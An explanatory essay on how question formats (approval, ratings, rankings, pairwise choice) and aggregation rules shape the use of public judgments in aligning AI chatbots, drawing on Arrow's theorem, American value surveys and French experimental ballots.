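# Rating scales and forced choice for turning public values into AI behavior

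## Four ways of asking people what they value

Companies that build AI chatbots use human judgments to decide how the chatbots should behave. Paid workers compare draft answers, and in a few recent projects members of the public have told a developer how a model should handle contested questions. Anyone who collects these judgments has to decide whether people will approve options, rate them, rank them, or choose between two at a time. They also need an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns individual answers into one collective result. Because people disagree about what a good answer looks like, the same hundred people with the same opinions can produce different winners under different question formats or aggregation rules.

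Social choice theory is the study of such procedures. It grew out of an argument between two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, over how to pick a winner from more than two candidates. It took its modern form in 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued that AI developers should draw on this work instead of improvising. Respondents, the people whose judgment someone collects, are called voters in voting theory, participants in survey research, and annotators or labelers in machine learning.

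### One question in four formats

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a study of what people want from chatbots, used prompts such as "would universal basic income help the us economy?" Suppose a chatbot could answer that question in one of three ways. Answer A gives the arguments for and against and leaves the conclusion to the user. Answer B gives the same arguments and adds which way the evidence seems to lean. Answer C gives a firm verdict.

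In an approval format, the respondent marks each answer as acceptable or not, and may accept any number of them. Someone who accepts A and B but rejects C has shown which answers meet their cutoff for acceptability. A ranking doesn't show this, because a person can put three answers in order while finding all three awful. But the approvals don't show whether the respondent prefers A or B, or how far either one is above the cutoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* calls this cutoff a "threshold of acceptance" and points out that one cannot derive a person's approvals from the ranking, or the ranking from the approvals.

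A rating is a number or grade on a scale that the respondent gives to each answer independently of the others, such as 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C. Two answers can have the same rating. From the ratings, an analyst can tell the order of the answers and roughly where each one sits on the scale. With grades such as good, acceptable and terrible, the analyst can't tell whether the step from good to acceptable is as large as the step from acceptable to terrible. An analyst who does arithmetic on numerical ratings is assuming that a respondent who writes 6, 5, 4 has equal steps in mind, which the numbers suggest but don't guarantee.

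Ranking means ordering the answers from best to worst, for instance B, then C, then A. A ranking doesn't show whether the gap between first and second place is tiny or enormous. Long lists are also hard to rank, since people struggle to tell the seventh-best option from the eighth.

In a pairwise comparison, the respondent sees two answers and picks the better one. This is the usual format in chatbot training, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), and engineers who collect rankings often split them into pairs afterward. Three answers make three pairs, four make six, and ten make 45, so in practice each respondent judges only some of them. A complete and consistent set of comparisons from one person amounts to a ranking. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), experimenters who asked about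 pairs separately often found people who preferred one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Kenneth May suggested in 1954 that such people weigh several criteria and, in each pair, choose the option that does better on most of them, which is a sensible method but can still produce a cycle.

A ranking or comparison is a forced choice if the respondent has no way to answer "equal", "both" or "neither". Some counting shows what this costs. With three options and ties permitted, a person can give 13 different orderings; a forced ranking leaves 6. Someone who sees no difference between A and B has to invent one, and the dataset then holds no trace of the invention. (For comparison, approval of three options allows 8 different answers, and ratings from 0 to 10 allow 1,331.)

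Rankings and comparisons supply only ordinal information, which is the order in which a respondent prefers the options. Cardinal information also includes how strongly the respondent prefers one option to another. Ratings supply it if respondents treat the steps on the scale as equal. Interpersonal comparability is the further assumption that one person's units of preference can be compared with another's, so that a gain of three points for one respondent outweighs a loss of two for another.

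Conitzer and colleagues list three requirements for a format: people should find it natural, their answers should reveal something about their values, and developers should be able to train a model on the result. A free-text comment box meets the first two well but, at least with the methods of 2024, meets the third poorly. Asking people to sort chatbot answers alphabetically would be natural and produce usable data, but would reveal nothing about their values. The paper also raises the possibility of letting each respondent choose a format, including imprecise ratings such as "between 7 and 9", which elections hardly ever allow.

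### Rules for combining the answers

With approvals the obvious rule is to count them: the option that the most respondents accept wins.

Ratings leave more choice in how to combine responses. One can take the mean of an option's ratings, which voting theorists call score voting, or the median, which is the middle grade when the grades are ordered from best to worst. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki built a voting system called majority judgment around the median. Unlike the mean, which requires numbers that can be added, the median requires only grades that can be ordered. It is also less sensitive to extreme ratings. Lowering one rating from 3 to 0 always lowers the mean, but doesn't change the median if it was already above 3.

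For rankings and comparisons, Condorcet proposed looking at the options two at a time. The Condorcet winner is the option that a majority prefers to each of the others, but there may not be one. The Copeland rule works even then, because it orders options by how many of these majority contests they win. If there is a Condorcet winner, it always ranks first because it wins every contest.

Borda's method gives each option points according to its rank. With three options, each respondent's favorite gets 2 points, the second choice 1 and the last choice 0. Adding up an option's votes across all its head-to-head contests gives the same total, so the Borda score reflects how often, on average, respondents prefer that option to the others. Halpern and colleagues apply this to chatbots by defining a response's Borda score as the probability that a randomly chosen respondent prefers it to a randomly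 drawn alternative. Copeland's rule uses the same head-to-head contests but ignores the margin of victory, which Borda's method counts.

### A hundred people and three winners

Suppose that 100 people have the following opinions of the three answers about basic income, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Respondents | A: both sides, no conclusion | B: both sides, tentative conclusion | C: firm verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
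| 51 people | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 29 people | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 20 people | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The group of 51 slightly prefer the balanced summary but find every option tolerable. The group of 29 want some sort of conclusion and see no value in A. The group of 20 want a verdict and see little value in anything else. Everyone answers sincerely, and in the approval format everyone approves any option that meets the same threshold.

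| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority contests won (Copeland) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda points | 102 | 129 | 69 | B |
| Mean rating | 3.06 | 5.65 | 6.65 | C |
| Median rating | 6 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Approvals, bar at 4 | 51 | 80 | 100 | C |
| Approvals, bar at 5 | 51 | 80 | 49 | B |
| Approvals, bar at 6 | 51 | 29 | 49 | A |

A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both B and C by 51 to 49. It also has the best median, because 51 people out of 100 are enough to determine the middle grade. B has the highest Borda score, at 0.645, against 0.51 for A and 0.345 for C, because it beats C by 80 to 20, loses to A by two votes, and is nobody's last choice. C has the highest mean because the 49 gain more from it than the 51 lose. Moving from A to C takes two points from each of the 51, or 102 in total, and gives the other 49 a total of 461.

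The approval rows are the oddest, because the winner changes with the bar even though nobody's opinion of any answer does. With the bar at 4, everybody accepts C. At 5 the 51 drop C, and at 6 they also drop B, so A wins with the same 51 approvals it had all along. C wins again with the bar at 7, 8 or 9, and B wins at 10. A survey that uses the word "acceptable" leaves each respondent to set the bar, and real respondents will not all set it in the same place.

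The case for the chatbot giving answer A is that a majority prefers it to every other option, but that majority barely cares, and the remaining 49 people think A is worthless. B is the compromise, and Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favoring just this kind of broad acceptability over depth of support. They also repeat the old complaint that the rule rewards bland options over distinctive ones. Voting theorists still disagree about whether the Condorcet winner or the Borda winner has the better claim. C does the most good in total, if the numbers can be taken at face value, but it is the last choice of 51 people in 100.

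Rankings and comparisons could not have shown that C had the highest mean rating. If the 51 had given ratings of 10, 1 and 0 instead of 6, 5 and 4, and everyone else had answered the same way, every ranking and pairwise vote would be unchanged, but A would have the highest mean, at 5.10, against 4.61 for C and 3.61 for B. A developer who had only the rankings could not tell which of the two populations had answered. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that populations that produce identical comparison data can differ in which response is best for them on average.

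The values in the example were invented to make the rules disagree, and with real respondents the rules may well agree. But they can disagree even for a small, ordinary group. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, five voters grade three candidates from 0 to 4. One candidate has the best mean, another has the best median, and the third beats both of the others in majority contests. Rules can also disagree when they all use the same answer format. Conitzer and colleagues apply three well-known rules to 23 rankings of three options. Borda's rule puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which resolves a cycle of majority preferences by dropping the narrowest majority in it, puts B first.

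### Arrow's theorem

Arrow approached the matter from the other end. Instead of proposing a rule and looking for its faults, he wrote down what a rule ought to do and asked which rules did it. Respondents rank the options, ties allowed, and the rule should

- work whatever the rankings turn out to be;
- return an ordering of the options, never a circle;
- put X above Y if every respondent does;
- have no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always prevail;
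- settle the order of X and Y by looking only at how respondents order X and Y.

The last of these is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's theorem is that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are three or more options.

Majority comparison fails to produce an ordering when the majority preferences form a circle. If one person ranks the options A, B, C, a second B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. The hundred people in the example avoid this because their three options lie along a line, from no verdict to a firm one, and each person likes an option less the further it lies from a favorite point on that line. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority comparison always yields an ordering when preferences have this shape and the number of voters is odd. The theorem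 is therefore less of a concern for a developer whose question really has a single dimension, but questions about chatbot behavior will often have several.

Borda's rule breaks down on independence. Let the 51 change their minds about C only, moving it from last place to second, so that they now rank the options A, C, B. Nobody has reconsidered A against B. Yet B's total falls from 129 to 78 while A's stays at 102, and the collective order of A and B has flipped. (C, with 120 points, now beats them both.)

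Of the five conditions, independence has drawn much of the controversy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes how little anyone has written in its defense. Gerry Mackie objected that it discards information that is relevant in any ordinary sense. In the 2000 US presidential election, for example, it would bar a rule from using voters' views on Ralph Nader to rank Al Gore and George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the same ballot. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual lesson is that anyone who wants to combine rankings without dictators or small groups with a veto has to relax independence. For AI, this means that the set of answers a developer happens to show people can affect how two of those answers compare.

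Arrow's theorem covers only rules that take orderings as input. Arrow chose this limit because he thought it meaningless to add one person's utility to another's, so information about intensity would be useless even if someone managed to measure it. Ratings fall outside the limit. If respondents grade each option and the rule orders the options by median grade, all five conditions hold once they are reworded for grades, since an option's median depends only on its own grades. Arrow came to accept this late in life. In a 2012 interview, he described voters who class each option as good, very good or bad, and called this a way of thinking "not included in my theorem".

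Grades avoid Arrow's impossibility result only if a grade means the same thing to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that some people are tougher graders than others, so an A from one person need not be a stronger signal than a B from another. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people's standards can differ widely enough, their grades contain no more information than rankings would, and an impossibility result much like Arrow's applies. Amartya Sen had reached a similar conclusion about numbers in 1970, showing that cardinal information does not remove the impossibility unless it can be compared between people.

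Each rule requires respondents' ratings to be comparable in a different way. Counting approvals requires a shared threshold for approval, and taking a median requires a shared understanding of the grades. Taking a mean requires a one-point difference to mean the same thing to everyone, although a harsh grader who takes two points off every option does not change the order of the means. In the example, C wins because the 51 stay between 4 and 6 while the other 49 use most of the scale. C has a good claim to win if the 51 are close to indifferent, but not if they simply avoid the ends of the scale, and the ratings alone cannot show which is true. Analysts sometimes rescale each respondent's ratings to a common range, which amounts to assuming that differences in range reflect how people use the scale rather than how strongly they feel.

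### Where public answers enter a model

Developers have put public answers to work in written principles, in comparison data and in scoring rubrics.

Written principles are instructions in ordinary language. In constitutional AI, a method introduced by the company Anthropic, people write a list of principles and an AI system applies them to produce the judgments that train the model. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, maintains a comparable document, its Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts and explained their choices. Researchers, partly with a reasoning model's help, looked for places where the participants disagreed with the Spec and drafted changes. OpenAI adopted some of these, deferred others and set others aside. In a process like this, employees weigh the rankings as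 evidence against safety policy and practical constraints, and no voting rule decides the outcome.

Engineers can train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, known as comparison data, so that it scores new responses. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. When respondents disagree, the training procedure still combines their views by some rule, even if no one has thought about that rule. Conitzer and colleagues propose choosing the rule explicitly. Several people would rank the same responses, the chosen rule would merge their rankings, and engineers would then train the reward model on the result.

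The choice of responses to compare also matters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a study of 15,000 people, in representative samples from five countries, whose preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading language models. If the candidate responses are all very similar, people with quite different values have little to disagree about, and a model cannot learn from the data how their values differ. Ratings or approvals of the same responses would have the same problem.

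A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a prompt, which a developer can use to score a model's answers. Hitzig and colleagues built theirs from the public's own ratings. Participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10. A negative rating meant that the model should avoid the behavior, and a rating further from zero meant that the participant cared more about it. On the basic income prompt, the average rating was positive for presenting arguments on both sides and negative for taking a clear, one-sided stance. In the fuller version of the rubric, these averages help set how much each criterion counts toward the final score. One participant's 10 adds twice as much to the average as another's 5, so the score depends on interpersonal comparability, as did the mean rating that elected C.

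## Rating and ranking in surveys of human values

Survey researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether to ask people to rank or rate broad values such as freedom, equality and obedience. Most people approve of most of these values, so it is hard to find out which ones they would put first. A developer who asks the public whether a chatbot should be honest, helpful and respectful has the same problem.

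### Rokeach's rankings and Schwartz's ratings

The psychologist Milton Rokeach gave respondents two lists of 18 values and asked them to put each list in order of importance. The first list held end-states a person might hope for, such as salvation or a world at peace, and the second held ways of behaving, such as being honest or logical. *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981* (Rokeach and Ball-Rokeach, 1989) draws on four national surveys that used the first list.

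Rokeach defined a value as a belief that one way of living is preferable to its opposite, so his definition already involves comparison. Jacoby (2011), in *Measuring Value Choices*, sets out the resulting argument for ranking. Values guide decisions when they conflict, and people then act on whichever matters more to them. If someone rates both freedom and social order "very important", those ratings don't indicate what they would think of a curfew, but ranking the two would give some indication.

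Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, used ratings instead. Respondents to his survey rate each of 56 values from 0 ("not important") to 7 ("of supreme importance"), or −1 if they oppose it. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, objected that a ranking forces people to order values they hold equally and to compare values they may feel they can't compare, such as their own health and social order. A ranking also can't show that someone rejects a value. This matters across cultures, because people in one country may want to avoid a goal that people in another admire.

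Schwartz also doubted that people consult a precise order of values when they act. He argued that they are usually only loosely aware that their values conflict, and that they often avoid the conflict by seeing one value as more relevant to the situation. If he is right, a ranking measures a decision that people seldom make outside the survey.

Rokeach and Schwartz both aim to measure how important values are relative to one another. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a plan for the European Social Survey, Schwartz (2023) agrees that trade-offs between values guide behavior. Going to church, for instance, may express tradition at the expense of pleasure. He therefore collects ratings and corrects them for each respondent's general tendency to rate high or low. This leaves much of the comparison to the analyst, whereas Rokeach has respondents make it themselves.

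### Thirteen qualities in a child

The 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, included an experiment that compared rating and ranking. The questions came from the sociologist Melvin Kohn, who had studied which qualities parents want in their children. His list of 13 qualities included honesty, good manners, obedience, responsibility and an interest in how and why things happen.

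The survey's designers randomly divided respondents into three groups. Two groups ranked the qualities, and a small difference in wording between them had little effect. Ranking 13 items is tedious, so the designers used Kohn's shortcut, in which respondents named the three most desirable qualities and the best of those three, then the three least important and the least important of all. This sorts the list into five levels holding one, two, seven, two and one qualities. The third group rated each quality separately on five steps, from "extremely important" to "not at all important".

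*The Measurement of Values for Children*, a working paper on the experiment, gives results for the parents in the sample, 655 of whom ranked values and 318 of whom rated them.

| Quality | Ranked in the top three | Rated "extremely important" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| Good sense and sound judgment | 41.1% | 40.3% |
| Responsible | 34.2% | 38.1% |
| Obeys parents | 31.6% | 44.7% |
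| Self-control | 13.7% | 35.5% |
| Neat and clean | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Good student | 5.8% | 23.6% |
| Acts as a boy or girl should | 3.4% | 24.8% |

When responses were averaged over all parents, the two formats produced almost the same order for the 13 qualities, with a rank correlation of 0.966 (1 would mean identical orders). In both, honesty came first and "acting as a boy or girl should" came last. The choice of format therefore made little difference here for learning what parents as a group value most.

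Rating and ranking differ more in their percentages than in the order they give the qualities. Across all 13 qualities, the ranking percentages add up to 300, since every parent picks three, while the rating percentages add up to about 445, so the average parent called between four and five qualities extremely important. Nearly a quarter of parents rated being a good student extremely important, but only one in 17 put it in the top three. The order from the ratings also depends slightly on how they are counted. Obedience comes second by the number of "extremely important" answers, but good sense is just ahead of it by mean rating.

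The larger disagreement was over how parents differ from one another. The working paper used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that explain which answers go together. In the rankings it found one dimension, running from parents who favored self-direction (qualities such as judgment, responsibility and curiosity) to parents who favored conformity (obedience, manners and cleanliness). In the ratings it found two dimensions, one for each set of qualities, with a correlation of 0.68, meaning that parents who rated self-direction highly tended to rate conformity highly too.

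So the rankings suggest a country divided between two ideas of a good child, and the ratings suggest parents who want both, some more keenly than others. The published article, Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, came to the same general verdict: the formats agree on the order of the values in the sample, and disagree on the structure underneath. (Formats can also disagree when people judge chatbots.)

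The working paper leaned toward rankings because parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 44 percent of the variation along the ranking dimension, compared with 27 percent for the corresponding contrast in the ratings. This is decent evidence that the rankings measured real differences in values. But the paper called the fit of the one-dimensional model to the rankings only marginally acceptable, and some of the opposition it found between values was inevitable because ranking one value higher pushes others lower.

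### Why ranks push values apart

Suppose four parents rate three qualities from 1 to 5 and then rank them. An analyst gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third.

| Parent | Ratings: honesty, obedience, curiosity | Rank points: honesty, obedience, curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 5, 3, 4 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 3 | 5, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 4 | 5, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 |

Obedience and curiosity have a correlation of 0.6 in the ratings, because the first two parents care about both and the last two care about neither. In the rank points, the correlation is −1. Each parent has 6 points and gives 3 to honesty, so any extra point for obedience has to come from curiosity. Parents 1 and 3 also have the same rank points, although parent 1 rated obedience and curiosity two points higher than parent 3 did.

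Statisticians call data of this kind ipsative, meaning that every person's scores add up to the same total. Because the total is fixed, a higher score on one item requires lower scores on others, so the items tend to be negatively correlated. If k items vary equally, the average correlation between them is −1/(k−1). This is −0.5 for three items but only −0.08 for 13, so the effect on a typical pair is slight in a long list.

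The negative correlation that ranking creates can be strong between groups of items. If a list consists of two groups, their totals always have a correlation of −1, because the ranks add up to a fixed sum. Eight of Kohn's 13 qualities clustered as either self-direction or conformity in the ratings, so ranking the 13 would push the totals for these two groups somewhat toward a negative correlation regardless of what parents thought.

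The working paper used a form of factor analysis built for constant-sum data, in which the weights of the items on a dimension must add up to zero. If some qualities have positive weights, others must have negative ones. The model therefore guarantees a dimension with two opposed ends, and the parents' answers determine which qualities fall at which end. The position of obedience opposite curiosity is a finding about parents, but the model would have put some quality there however they had answered.

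### People who rate everything the same

The ratings had a flaw in the opposite direction. *Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) returned to the 468 adults, with and without children, who had rated the 13 qualities. Satisficing is Herbert Simon's word for settling on an acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. When every item on a list is a good thing, respondents can satisfice by rating them all extremely important.

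Almost 10 percent of respondents gave all 13 qualities the same rating, and another 11 percent made only one or two exceptions. People with less schooling gave higher ratings and varied them less, which fits the idea that telling the qualities apart takes effort. But parents did not draw finer distinctions than people without children, although Krosnick and Alwin expected them to because they had more reason to have thought about the subject.

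In *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, Krosnick and Alwin (1988) then removed the people who hardly differentiated between qualities in their ratings, a few at a time. Their model already separated out a general tendency to rate everything high or low, and in the full sample it gave a correlation of −0.12 between self-direction and conformity. After they removed everyone who gave the same rating to eight or more qualities, the correlation was −0.47. The link between education and self-direction also grew in absolute size, from 0.15 to 0.35. They concluded that without these respondents, ratings give much the same results as rankings, and that ranking may be the better method.

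I'd be wary of the last step in that argument.

The strictest cut removed more than two-fifths of the sample, which would tend to lower the correlation even if every rating were sincere. Someone who gives everything a 5 rates self-direction and conformity equally, so removing such people leaves those who favor one over the other. The result shows that the formats agree among people who separate the values, but not that the rest were careless. Some of them may value all 13 qualities equally, and these are the people Schwartz worried about. Krosnick and Alwin accept that real preferences account for some of the similarity in ratings, but they had no direct measure of effort to distinguish sincere raters from careless ones.

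Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, argued instead that ratings are the more valid measure. People can choose arbitrarily when a ranking task is hard, so a forced order may reflect no more thought than rating every value a 5. *Two of a kind* (Moors, Vriens and colleagues, 2016) reports that Maio and colleagues also found similar results from both formats among people who freely gave different values different ratings. Researchers still disagree about whether forcing the other respondents to choose reveals a preference they already hold or creates one.

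### The same people asked both ways

The 1980 experiment could not settle this, because nobody in it answered in both formats. Moors and colleagues used a Dutch internet panel in which 5,492 people answered questions about work twice in 2012, at least two months apart. The questions covered 17 aspects of a job, from good pay to learning new skills. Some people ranked the aspects both times, some rated them both times, and the others switched formats. Those who ranked chose their top three aspects and the least important one. The analysis of the ratings adjusted for how high each person's ratings were overall and looked at which aspects they rated higher or lower than the rest.

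Both formats revealed a group drawn to the work itself, such as interesting tasks and responsibility, and a group drawn to what comes with it, such as pay, security and good hours. Of the people who switched formats, between 42 and 45 percent were in the same one of these two groups both times, and fewer than 4 percent moved from one to the other. The share who stayed in the same group was similar among people who rated twice (41 percent) but much higher among people who ranked twice (68 percent). The comparison is rough, since the ratings sorted people into four groups and the rankings into three, but it suggests that rankings are more repeatable than ratings and that switching formats seldom reverses what a person seems to want.

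The fourth group in the ratings, between 10 and 13 percent of people, rated all the items almost the same. When these people had to rank, they fell into the three ranking groups in roughly the same proportions as everyone else. Moors and colleagues infer that forcing them to choose does not bias the picture of the groups. This result is reassuring about the sizes of the groups but less informative about the individuals, who may have had ordinary preferences that the rating format failed to draw out, or may have picked more or less at random.

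The two formats did give different results for pay. Among people drawn to pay and conditions, good pay came first in the rankings, ahead of pleasant colleagues. In the ratings it fell behind pleasant colleagues, equal treatment and job security. Moors and colleagues guess that people are comfortable putting pay in a top three, since everyone works for a living, but reluctant to rate it above worthier things. They could not test this. In the rankings, an item's position on the list also affected how often people chose it. The researchers found no such effect in the ratings.

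### Picking the most and least important

Some researchers ask for less than a full ranking. In a most-and-least question, also called best-worst scaling, the respondent picks the most and least important items from a small set. With three items, these two picks give the full order, and so all three pairwise comparisons.

Jacoby used such questions in a 2006 survey of Americans about freedom, equality, economic security, social order and morality. Five values make ten sets of three, and every pair of values appears in three of those sets, so Jacoby could check whether people contradicted themselves. Of the 812 people who completed all ten sets, about 70 percent made choices that fitted a single ranking, with no ties or circular preferences. Nobody gave the same answer all three times for every pair. In a similar survey from 2005, 88 percent made choices that fitted a ranking and 13 percent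 were consistent on every pair, so the 2006 figures may understate how consistent people are.

After that year's election, 652 people ranked the same five values outright. The typical person's two orders agreed fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.70, but the correlation was negative for 12 percent of people, and for six people the second order nearly reversed the first. Jacoby suspects these differences reflect measurement error more than real changes of mind. The method also affected which values helped predict people's party and ideology. The importance they gave to equality did so when Jacoby used the most-and-least answers, but not clearly when he used the rankings, and the reverse was true for freedom.

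Most-and-least questions can also come before a rating. In Schwartz's survey, respondents read each list, then choose and rate their most and least important values before rating the others, which gives them two fixed points on the scale. Picking the extremes first tends to spread out the later ratings, so fewer cluster at the top. McCarty and Shrum tested procedures of this kind, and Jacoby counts their work among the corrections that bring ratings very close to rankings. In *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz’s Values*, Lee, Soutar and Louviere went further and replaced Schwartz's ratings with best-worst scaling, and they thought the results had some advantages over the original.

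These designs ask people to distinguish between values without making them order a long list. They don't fully answer Schwartz's objection, though, because a person who thinks three values are equally important still has to name one as the least important.

### Response styles and comparisons between countries

Ratings are harder to interpret when researchers compare groups, because groups may use the scale differently. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, and a similar habit on an importance scale produces high ratings for everything. Extreme response style is a tendency to use the ends of the scale. The numbers printed on a scale can also affect how people use it. Suppose people in three countries have the same values but different response habits, and these are their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

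| Country | Honesty, obedience, curiosity | After subtracting the country's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate raters | 4, 3, 2 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Acquiescent raters | 5, 4, 3 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Extreme raters | 5, 3, 1 | +2, 0, −2 |

The raw averages suggest differences between the countries that aren't real. The second and third countries seem to value honesty more than the first, and curiosity seems to matter most in the second country and least in the third.

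Average ratings can also differ between groups within one country. In the American data, people who had not finished high school gave the 13 qualities an average rating of 4.21 out of 5, and college graduates gave them 4.00. If schooling has a similar effect elsewhere, two countries with different levels of education could have different averages even if their values were the same.

Schwartz's usual remedy is to use each person's average rating over all items as a statistical control. The alternative, known as centering, is to subtract that average from each of the person's ratings. In the table, centering brings the acquiescent country into line with the moderate one but leaves the extreme country looking twice as opinionated. Normalization could fix that by rescaling everyone's ratings to the same spread. Schwartz prefers not to do this because it magnifies random error in individual answers,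 and because he assumes that differences in spread reflect real differences in how sharply people distinguish among their values. Rankings avoid both response styles because everyone assigns the same set of ranks, but this applies the same correction to everybody, whether or not it was needed.

Even centering, which subtracts each person's average rating from their ratings, can remove real information along with any bias. Moors and colleagues point out that people may rate every aspect of a job highly because work matters a great deal to them. Centering also turns ratings into constant-sum data, because each person's centered ratings must add up to zero. For the four parents in the earlier example, it changes the correlation between obedience and curiosity from 0.6 to −0.38.

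## Approval and graded ballots at French presidential elections

Unlike a survey of values, an election has to produce a winner. At every French presidential election since 2002, researchers have invited people who had just voted to vote again, using experimental ballots that let them approve or rate every candidate. In the first round of the official election, each voter names one candidate, and if nobody gets a majority, the top two meet in a runoff.

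The 2002 ballots used approval. In 2007 researchers also tried majority judgment, a 0–2 rating scale, and a ranking method. Baujard and Igersheim (2007) covered the rating and approval ballots in *Expérimentation du vote par note et du vote par approbation*, a report for the French prime minister's strategy center. The later experiments are more informative about question formats because they used several rating scales at the same election.

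### Ten candidates in 2012

For *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?*, Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues (2014) set up experimental voting booths beside five official polling stations on April 22, 2012, the day of the first round. Two weeks earlier, registered voters had received a letter explaining the new ballots. Of the 4,319 people who voted officially, 2,340 agreed to fill in a second, anonymous ballot. It asked them which of the ten candidates they approved of, and then to rate all ten. The rating scale was 0, 1 or 2 in the city of Saint-Etienne, −1, 0 or 1 in the Normandy village of Louvigny, and any whole number from 0 to 20 in Strasbourg, as in French school marks. The candidate with the highest total would win.

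The table gives results for the six leading candidates, after the researchers weighted the ballots to match the national vote.

| Candidate | Official vote | Approvals | Official rank | Approval rank | Rank on (0,1,2) | Rank on (−1,0,1) | Rank on 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| François Hollande (Socialist) | 28.6% | 49.4% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nicolas Sarkozy (incumbent, right) | 27.2% | 40.5% | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
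| Marine Le Pen (far right) | 17.9% | 27.4% | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon (left) | 11.1% | 39.1% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| François Bayrou (center) | 9.1% | 39.2% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Eva Joly (Green) | 2.3% | 26.7% | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Hollande won in every format, but the gaps between candidates varied considerably. Sarkozy trailed him by a point and a half in the official vote and by nine points in approvals, where Bayrou and Mélenchon had nearly caught up with Sarkozy. Joly, with 2.3 percent of the official vote, had almost as many approvals as Le Pen.

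Baujard and colleagues call Sarkozy and Le Pen "exclusive" candidates, who arouse strong feelings for and against. They call Hollande, Bayrou and Mélenchon "inclusive" candidates, whom many people like without necessarily putting them first. Among people who voted for somebody else in the official election, 33 percent approved Bayrou, 31 percent Mélenchon and 30 percent Hollande, but only 19 percent approved Sarkozy and 12 percent Le Pen. The ratings followed the same pattern, with about half of respondents giving the two exclusive candidates a low grade, and more giving them a high grade than a middling one. The researchers also say that exclusive candidates' own voters approved few rivals, but the evidence for this is thin. Le Pen's voters approved 2.41 candidates on average, close to the 2.52 approved by Bayrou's voters.

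Inclusive candidates gain partly because the official ballot allows only one choice. The average respondent approved 2.58 candidates, and only a quarter approved just one. Tactical voting in the official election also explains some of the difference. Among respondents who used the 0 to 20 scale, 8.8 percent had officially voted for someone other than their top-rated candidate, and half of those votes went to Hollande. So the official result isn't a pure record of first preferences to compare with the approvals.

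The researchers presume that Bayrou, who came fifth officially, was the Condorcet winner, meaning he would have beaten any rival one on one. He didn't win under any of the experimental formats either, although he came second on both three-grade scales.

### The same three grades with a minus sign

Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017), in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, used the 2012 ballots to study how much the choice of scale mattered. They first looked for voters who approved one candidate and not another, but graded the second higher. These inconsistent ballots made up 3.77 percent of those with the (0,1,2) scale, 3.41 percent with (−1,0,1) and 8.9 percent with 0 to 20. Most of the reversals on the 0 to 20 scale were slight, and some reversals that are visible on a long scale would be ties on a short one. Almost a third of the consistent three-grade ballots gave the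 same grade to an approved candidate and an unapproved one, compared with 9 percent of the consistent 0 to 20 ballots. The researchers concluded that people do have an order of candidates in mind, and set the inconsistent ballots aside.

The two short scales, (0,1,2) and (−1,0,1), both have a low, a middle and a high grade, but voters used them differently. The mean grade was 0.56 on the (0,1,2) ballots and 0.82 on the (−1,0,1) ballots after adding 1 to every grade. If the numbers were only names for the three grades, these means should have matched.

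Le Pen's and Sarkozy's scores barely changed. Hollande's and Bayrou's rose 21 percent, Mélenchon's 35 percent and Joly's 80 percent, while those of the four least-known candidates more than doubled. Jacques Cheminade, who came last in every format, had the biggest gain, from 0.12 to 0.51. Le Pen fell from fifth place to eighth, behind Joly and two minor candidates, even though she received more top grades than any of them.

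At a referee's suggestion, the researchers raised the value of the top grade above 1 to see whether the two scales would then rank the candidates in the same order. No value worked, because Le Pen overtook all the small candidates only once the top grade was worth at least 7.5, and at that value Bayrou dropped from second place to fourth.

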